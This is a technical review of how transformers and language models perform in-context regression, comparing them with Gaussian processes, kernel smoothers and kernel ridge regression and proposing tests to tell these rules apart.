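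Other studies suggest that much of language models' success at numerical prediction comes from prior knowledge of the subject. Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, concluded that the models are relatively weak at finding patterns in raw data but very good at using domain knowledge. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), five language models received scientific data with meaningful variable names. With 5 examples, their median R² (the share of variance explained) was higher than that of three conventional machine-learning methods on 19 of 20 data sets. With 100 examples, it was higher on 10 of the 20. GP functions labelled only X and Y remove this advantage, so they are a cleaner test of learning from examples but a poor guide to how useful the models are on real data.

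### A likelihood test for preferred smoothness

Akata and colleagues also tried to find out what kind of function the models expect. Given the same examples as the model, a GP with a particular kernel predicts a normal distribution with some mean μ and variance s². The group calculated the log-likelihood of the model's answer ŷ under this distribution,

−½ ln(2πs²) − (ŷ − μ)²/(2s²)

and averaged it over many predictions. They repeated this for several kernels and took the kernel with the highest average as an approximation to the model's inductive bias, meaning its built-in expectations about functions.

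In one dimension, all the Qwen models' answers were most likely under the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces jagged functions, and least likely under the Gaussian kernel, even when the functions being predicted were smooth. The answers were also more likely under shorter length scales than longer ones. With more dimensions the preference reversed, and in three and four dimensions the answers were most likely under the Gaussian kernel.

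The difficulty is that the score depends on s as well as on μ. A rough kernel gives a wide distribution, which punishes a miss only lightly. The GPs in the test had a kernel variance of 1, although the functions had a variance of 0.001. With 49 examples, ℓ = 8 and noise of variance 0.001, s is typically about 0.034 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.22 for Matérn ½. The scores are then:

| Distance from the GP's mean | Gaussian kernel | Matérn ½ kernel |
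|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | −15 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −430 | −10 |

An accurate answer favours the Gaussian kernel by one or two points, while an answer that is off by 1 counts against it by about 420. One such miss outweighs about 280 answers that are off by only 0.03. The average can therefore reflect how often a model makes large errors rather than how strongly it is biased toward smooth functions.

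The reversal in higher dimensions may have a similarly simple cause. With few neighbours, all the kernels give wide distributions with means not far from zero. If the model's answers are also small, as they should be for labels with a standard deviation of 0.045, every kernel's mean is close enough to them that the narrowest distribution, which comes from the smoothest kernel, scores best. A model that always answered 0 would therefore appear to prefer smooth functions. In four dimensions, the reported totals average about −0.75 per prediction for the Gaussian kernel and −0.88 for Matérn ½, while an answer exactly at the mean of a distribution with variance 1 scores −0.92.

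Akata and colleagues checked their test by replacing the language model with GPs whose kernels they knew, and the test failed to identify the right kernel. When a GP with the Gaussian kernel predicted smooth functions, its predictions were much more likely under Matérn ½ than under the Gaussian kernel. They attribute this to the larger variances of rough kernels, which they call variance inflation. But a wide distribution has a lower density at its centre than a narrow one, so width alone can't make a prediction near the centre more likely. The predictions must often have differed from those of the GP used to score them, perhaps because the two GPs had different variances or length scales.

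As a correction, the group treated each answer as a draw with some extra variance τ², which changes s² to s² + τ² for every kernel. They estimated a single τ² from all predictions and kernels together. Adding the same variance everywhere makes the widths more alike, so the comparison depends more on how close the answers are to each kernel's mean. With this correction, the Qwen models' answers became more likely under smoother kernels for some functions, but the preference for short length scales remained. The paper does not report whether the corrected test recovers the kernel of a known GP, which readers would need to know to trust it. The abstract's claim that the models' predictions are most likely under less smooth kernels is based on the uncorrected test.

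The likelihoods are another reason to doubt the scale of the data. In the supplement, the 8-billion-parameter model has an average log-likelihood of −6,390 per prediction on smooth one-dimensional functions under the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 8. If s² includes the noise variance, it is at least 0.001, so the mean squared distance between the answers and the GP's predictions must be at least 12.8. The root-mean-square distance is then at least 3.6, or 80 times the standard deviation of the labels. For the mean absolute error to stay below 0.036 as well, some errors would have to be in the hundreds. The stated variances, the learning curves and this table are therefore hard to reconcile, and the calculation for the copying rule holds only if the variances are correct.

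### What post-training changed

In the last experiment, the group trained the models further on one-dimensional functions from the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 8, where the likelihoods had been lowest. They froze the original weights and trained small matrices added to every layer. One version used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct label as text. The other used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. The reward was the negative absolute error.

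Both methods reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error on new functions, bringing it closer to that of GP regression. The next table shows the average log-likelihood under the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 8 after 2,000 training steps.

| Model and test functions | Before | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
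| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

The authors see some evidence here that reinforcement learning generalises better, because GRPO helped on both kinds of function while fine-tuning did harm on the jagged ones. But the 14-billion-parameter model barely changed under GRPO, and fine-tuning made its answers slightly less likely even on the kind of function it had trained on. (The supplement lists that drop of 190 as a gain.)

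A change in expected smoothness is only one possible reason for these improvements. A model can also lower its absolute error, and raise its likelihood under every kernel, by learning the typical size of the labels and no longer giving extreme answers. Akata and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose predictions became more likely under all the kernels after training. Plotting a predictor that always outputs zero and a tuned smoother beside the model's curves from before and after training would show how much of the gain came from better use of the examples.

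## Changing the input or the model to find out what it computes

On functions from a Gaussian process, a model's average error shows how far its predictions are from KRR's, but not in which direction. In the earlier task with examples 0.05 apart and label noise of variance 0.1, KRR has an error of 0.017 and the best kernel smoother has 0.021. A model that ran KRR and then shrank every answer by 4.5% would have an error of 0.019, and so would a model that ran KRR on half the prompts and the smoother on the other half. To tell such models apart, an experimenter needs prompts where the candidate rules give clearly different answers, which may be rare in an ordinary test set.

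The model could be a copier, which repeats the nearest example's label; a kernel smoother; or a kernel ridge regression (KRR) solver. The test that takes the least work only re-sorts existing results, and the ones that take the most require training a new network.

### Sorting the errors by distance

The first test groups the test queries by distance to the nearest example and averages the error within each group. The grouping uses only the input positions, so KRR remains the best predictor in every group. The table gives the expected squared errors for a query midway between two noiseless examples, calculated from the kernel's formula.

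| Distance to each example | Copier | Smoother | KRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5h | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| h | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2h | 1.73 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 3h | 1.98 | 1.48 | 1.00 |

At a distance of one bandwidth, the smoother and KRR have nearly equal error, so a test set of mostly such queries can't distinguish them. At two bandwidths, the smoother's error is above 1, which is worse than always predicting zero. An error above 1 in the most distant group is therefore a sign that a model averages labels without its predictions returning to zero.

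### Queries outside the sampled region

Random test sets may contain few queries far from the context points, so the next step is to add some deliberately. In the two-point example, where h = 1 and the labels are 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1, the copier and the smoother both predict about 1 for a query at 4, while KRR predicts close to 0.

A result near zero is inconclusive, because an attention head whose query also attends to itself also returns to zero. A wrong answer is hard to interpret too, because the network may never have trained on such queries. Kang and colleagues compared a prior-data fitted transformer with a Gaussian process fitted to house prices in Sacramento. The two agreed closely across most of the map but differed in areas with no nearby sales.

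A query just outside the range of the examples is more informative. At 1.5, half a bandwidth beyond the last example, only KRR predicts a value above the largest label, so a model that consistently does the same on prompts like this one is not averaging the labels.

### New bandwidths

An experimenter can also keep the inputs fixed and draw the labels from a GP with a different h. The next table gives the expected errors for the same two inputs and a query at 1.5. The smoother and the first version of KRR keep the training bandwidth of 1.

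| h of the functions | Copier | Smoother | KRR fixed at h = 1 | KRR with the correct h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the rougher functions, a network that had learned KRR perfectly at h = 1 would have a higher error than one that copies. A low error therefore doesn't show that a model has learned KRR, so the experimenter has to compare the model's outputs with each rule's outputs on the same prompts.

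### New label noise

With the inputs fixed, all three rules predict a weighted sum of the labels, Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ. If the experimenter keeps the function fixed and redraws label noise of variance s many times, the output varies with variance

s · Σᵢ aᵢ²

The ratio of output variance to noise variance is therefore the sum of the squared label weights, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the true function. At the query 1.5, the ratio is 1 for the copier, 0.61 for the smoother and 1.29 for KRR. Positive weights that sum to one can't give a ratio above 1, so a larger value rules out every kind of label averaging. KRR amplifies the noise here because it extrapolates. The ratio depends on the query's position, and in the middle of a dense context every rule except copying would give a value well below 1.

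### Moving one label

The experimenter can also measure each label's weight by slightly changing only that label and dividing the change in the output by the change in the label.

| Rule | Response to the label at 0 | Response to the label at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 1 |
| Smoother | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| KRR | −0.33 | 1.08 |

The negative response is the clearest sign of a correction for overlap. When the label at 0 rises, the upward trend from 0 to 1 becomes less steep, and KRR's prediction for inputs beyond 1 falls.

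Doubling the change in the label in this test should double the change in the output. If it doesn't, the weights the model gives the examples depend on the labels, as they would if it estimated the bandwidth from them. Shuffling the pairs checks for order locality, because under all three rules an example's weight doesn't depend on its place in the sequence.

The largest response should also shrink as the context grows. In Nagler's theory, a predictor's variance vanishes if replacing one example changes the output by an amount that falls faster than 1/√n. A model that copies the nearest label fails this condition because its response to that label is 1 at every context length.

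### Repeated examples

The smoother gives every copy of a repeated example full weight, while KRR corrects for the repetition. Suppose the context contains three copies of (−1, 1) and one of (1, −1), with h = 1 and λ = 0.01, and the query is 0. All four examples are equally far from the query, so the smoother predicts their average, (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

For KRR, the three copies share a coefficient u, and the example on the right has a coefficient v. The kernel value is 1 between copies and exp(−2) = 0.135 between the two sides, so the linear system reduces to

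3.01u + 0.135v = 1
0.406u + 1.01v = −1

The solution is u = 0.384 and v = −1.144. At the query, each bump has fallen to 0.607 of its peak height, so the prediction is 0.607 × (3u + v), or about 0.004. The copies barely change KRR's prediction, apart from averaging away a little noise. A copier outputs 1 or −1, depending on how it breaks the tie.

An answer near zero could also come from a model that always predicts zero, so the test needs a second prompt in which every label is 1.

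| Rule | Labels 1, 1, 1, −1 | All labels 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 |
| Smoother | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Smoother whose query attends to itself | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| One step of preconditioned Richardson | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| KRR | 0.004 | 1.06 |

Dividing the first answer by the second cancels any overall shrinkage, so both smoothers give 0.5. An intermediate value may mean that the network partly corrects for overlap but has too few layers to finish. With a step size of 1, preconditioned Richardson iteration gives 0.15 after one step, 0.05 after two and 0.02 after three.

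Training inputs come from a continuous distribution, so exact repeats almost never occur, and a network may handle them badly even if it handles ordinary prompts well. A fairer test moves the copies slightly apart. With inputs at −1.1, −1 and −0.9, all labelled 1, the smoother still predicts 0.50 and KRR predicts 0.11. KRR's prediction rises because three equal labels in a row suggest that the function is flat there, so it should fall more slowly toward the query. With a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.1, KRR predicts 0.015. In five dimensions even near-repeats are rare, so it may be better to search a large set of ordinary prompts for queries with many examples clustered on one side.

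### Recovering coefficients from 200 queries

The tests so far change the labels or inputs and measure the prediction at one query. Yan and colleagues instead keep the context fixed and collect predictions at many queries. A KRR prediction is a sum of bumps centred on the context inputs, so enough predictions determine the bumps' heights.

The idea comes from work on linear functions. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) took a transformer's predictions at 2d test inputs and solved for the d coefficients they implied. The training functions came from two groups with different average coefficients, so the best predictor has to weight the groups according to the examples so far. The implied coefficients were almost identical to the best predictor's at every prompt length.

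For the Gaussian kernel, Yan's group proceeds as follows:

1. Take one context with n examples and draw 200 probe queries from the input distribution.
2. Record the model's 200 predictions in a vector F. For intermediate layers, a separately trained linear readout supplies the predictions.
3. Fill a matrix Φ with the kernel values between each probe query and each context input.
4. Find the coefficients w that minimise ‖F − Φw‖² + τ‖w‖², with τ = 0.00001.
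5. Compute the cosine similarity between these induced weights and KRR's coefficients for the same context, then average over many contexts.

The induced weights describe the model's outputs, and the network doesn't have to store them anywhere. The fit produces coefficients for any predictor, including one that doesn't use bumps. The part of F that the fit can't reproduce therefore matters too, because the cosine ignores it.

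A high cosine similarity can be misleading. In the two-point example, the bumps that match the smoother's values at both context inputs have heights 0 and 0.62, while KRR's coefficients are −0.96 and 1.58. The cosine similarity between the two pairs is 0.86, even though the smoother makes no correction for overlap. Accidental agreement is less likely with 40 coefficients, but running a tuned smoother through the same procedure would show what score plain averaging gets.

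When examples are close together, the predictions also contain little information about the difference between their coefficients. For two inputs 0.1 apart, for example, coefficients of 1 and −1 produce a curve that stays within about 0.06 of zero. The τ term keeps the fit stable, but it pulls these differences towards zero.

### Controls for the recovered coefficients

Yan and colleagues tested whether the trained readouts alone could produce the rising similarity to KRR across layers, since each had learned to predict the labels. They replaced the trained transformer with a randomly initialised one, and tried both the original readouts and new ones trained on it. With 40 examples, the similarity stayed near zero at every layer in both cases and the error hardly fell, so a readout alone can't produce the effect.

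In a second control, they applied the trained model's own final normalisation and prediction head to each layer instead of the separate readouts. The error was noisier in the middle layers, but the predictions approached those of the separate readouts and agreed closely with them in the last layers. The similarity to KRR again rose with depth.

The third control kept the model and its prompts but used the wrong kernel, both for KRR and in the recovery. This was the arc-cosine kernel, which comes from the theory of very wide neural networks. The model's similarity to arc-cosine KRR rose at first and then declined in the later layers, while its similarity to Gaussian KRR kept rising. The transformer's error was also close to that of Gaussian KRR and clearly different from that of the arc-cosine version. The model therefore does not match all kernel methods equally well. A Gaussian kernel with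 a slightly wrong bandwidth h would have been a more demanding comparison, since it would show how precisely the outputs determine h.

The last control changed the noise in the test labels. The researchers measured errors against the noiseless function and divided the transformer's error by KRR's. KRR kept the λ that matched the training noise. The ratio generally moved closer to 1 in later layers, and in the last layers it was above 1 for small test noise and below 1 for large noise. The transformer can beat KRR because the training λ is no longer optimal once the noise changes. Yan and colleagues suggest that having a limited number of layers works like stopping a solver early, which reduces accuracy when the labels are nearly clean and improves it when they are noisy.

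This result is useful because it predicts a specific departure from KRR. But a shrunken KRR prediction could have the same effect, so it would help to measure the response to single labels at several noise levels.

### Blocking the query's view of the examples

Researchers can also change the network so that it can't use a suspected shortcut. Mittal and colleagues did this with a bottleneck, where one transformer compresses the context into a short vector and a second network receives only that vector and the query. The query can't attend to the examples, so the model can't copy or average the labels of the query's neighbours in the usual way. They compared this model with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

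If comparing the query with its neighbours were why transformers fail on unfamiliar inputs, the bottleneck should help. The researchers tested this for regression and classification on queries with three times the usual spread, leaving the distributions of functions and context examples unchanged. They also tested it on three reasoning tasks, including Raven's matrices (a pattern puzzle from intelligence tests), using new combinations of familiar parts.

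Both models did well on the training distribution, and the ordinary transformer was usually slightly better. Both became much worse at regression on the wider queries, and the bottleneck model worsened slightly more. Both handled classification and the reasoning tasks fairly well, with little difference between them.

The bottleneck model had usually extracted the right information. For linear regression, for example, a linear readout could recover the function's coefficients from the short vector. Training the model explicitly to store the correct values brought almost no improvement. When the researchers edited the vector to represent a different function, the predictions changed to match, but the same kind of edit failed in the ordinary transformer.

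They then replaced the second network with the true formula. For linear regression, the program multiplied the coefficients from the vector by the query. With this change, the model generalised far better to the wider queries on most tasks. The main exception was regression on functions from small neural networks, where the model would have to infer all the weights of the hidden network from the examples.

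The error in the linear case therefore came mostly from applying the coefficients, not from finding them. Multiplication is harder for a network than for a program because the network learns to approximate it over the range of numbers in its training data. If the coefficient is 2 and the training inputs rarely exceed 2, little in its training teaches the network that 2 × 6 is 12.

The experiment weakens the common argument that a transformer's failure on distant queries shows it has learned the shortcut of averaging neighbours. A model with no access to those neighbours failed in much the same way, so the failure alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Ordinary transformers may still use the shortcut, but removing it was not enough to make the model generalise.

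On GP functions, the correct solution includes comparing the query with the context examples. A closer equivalent of the hard-coded formula would therefore have a network output one coefficient wᵢ per example and a program compute Σᵢ wᵢ k(xᵢ, q). If the errors on distant queries disappeared, the original network would be computing or combining the similarities k(xᵢ, q) incorrectly. If the errors remained, the coefficients would be wrong.

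### When the labels leave the training range

Experiments on simpler functions have found similar failures when the functions change instead of the queries. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 small transformers on noiseless lines f(x) = ax + b. In the main experiments, they drew the training coefficients and inputs from a standard normal distribution. They then drew test coefficients with larger standard deviations.

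At the training scale, a 12-layer transformer had almost no error, while averaging the three nearest labels gave an error of 0.03. With coefficients ten times as large, the transformer's error was 73.5, compared with 4.0 for averaging and 199 for always predicting zero. The transformer therefore wasn't averaging the three nearest labels, since the error of that method stays at about 1–2% of the zero predictor's at both scales.

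The models' outputs also flattened at what the researchers call boundary values. When the coefficients and inputs in training came from between −5 and 5, the largest possible training label was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30, and predictions levelled off at about 30 even when the right answer was much higher. Training on wider ranges widened these limits but made the models less accurate on small values.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, extended the work to polynomials of degree 1 to 6 and added kernel methods to the comparison. They trained on coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, then widened the range of the coefficients by a factor σ. The table divides their errors for straight lines by the variance of the labels, 4σ²/9.

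| σ | Transformer | Kernel smoother | KRR with a Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 39% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 61% | 6% | 0.5% |

The relative errors of the kernel methods hardly change, because multiplying every label in a prompt by ten also multiplies their predictions by ten. The same is true of copying and least squares. When the researchers scaled the labels directly, the transformer's answers grew much more slowly than the labels. This test can't distinguish copying from smoothing or KRR, but a model that fails it isn't using any of the three at that scale.

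The group looked for the cause in the architecture. Most transformers normalise the final internal vector before converting it into a prediction, and the group proved that this puts a fixed limit on the output. But a model trained without this step did no better, with an error of 36 at σ = 10 compared with 27 for the standard model. Attention in the first layer also became concentrated when the query moved outside the training range. The number of positions effectively in use, measured by 1/Σaᵢ², where the aᵢ are now attention weights, fell to about 1.8 for queries from a range nine times as wide. Flattening the attention didn't repair the predictions, even in models trained with flattened attention from the start, so the concentration may accompany the failure without being its main cause.

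Naim and colleagues take the collapse as evidence against the idea that transformers run a regression algorithm. It is strong evidence against an exact algorithm that works at any scale, but weaker evidence against an approximate one. The construction by Yan and colleagues, for example, approximates squares and reciprocals only over a limited interval, so a network could use it to run regression on ordinary prompts and still fail in the same way when the numbers become too large.

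In one training change, they divided each prompt's labels by their typical size and multiplied the prediction by the same number afterwards, and they report that the general failure remained. When only the coefficients grow, however, this procedure produces the same distribution of prompts for every σ, so the relative error can't increase with σ. Any remaining relative failure must come from shifts in the inputs. In a GP experiment, the same rescaling would easily separate errors caused by large numbers from errors in the rule itself.

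*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness with a cleaner test. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer to solve systems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, then changed the distribution of the right-hand sides but not that of the matrices. The speed of gradient descent depends on the matrix, so a network running gradient descent should have stayed accurate, but the transformer became much less accurate. The equivalent test for kernel regression would change only the labels and keep the inputs, and therefore the matrix K, the same.

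Other evidence suggests that the outcome depends partly on the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the diversity of the linear functions used in training. With low diversity, transformers did well only on functions like those they had trained on. Above a certain level of diversity, they switched to a solution that worked across the whole space of tasks, and similar transitions occurred in nonlinear regression. A narrow training distribution can therefore produce failures that a broader one prevents. This does not establish whether diversity also protects a model from labels far larger than any in training, where Naim's group found that widening the range reduced precision.

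Most GP experiments use a single bandwidth, signal variance and noise level, so the training distribution is very narrow. One could train a second model on a range of signal variances and repeat the label-scaling and repeated-example tests on both models. This would show whether a failure at large scales is evidence about the rule the first model uses on ordinary prompts.
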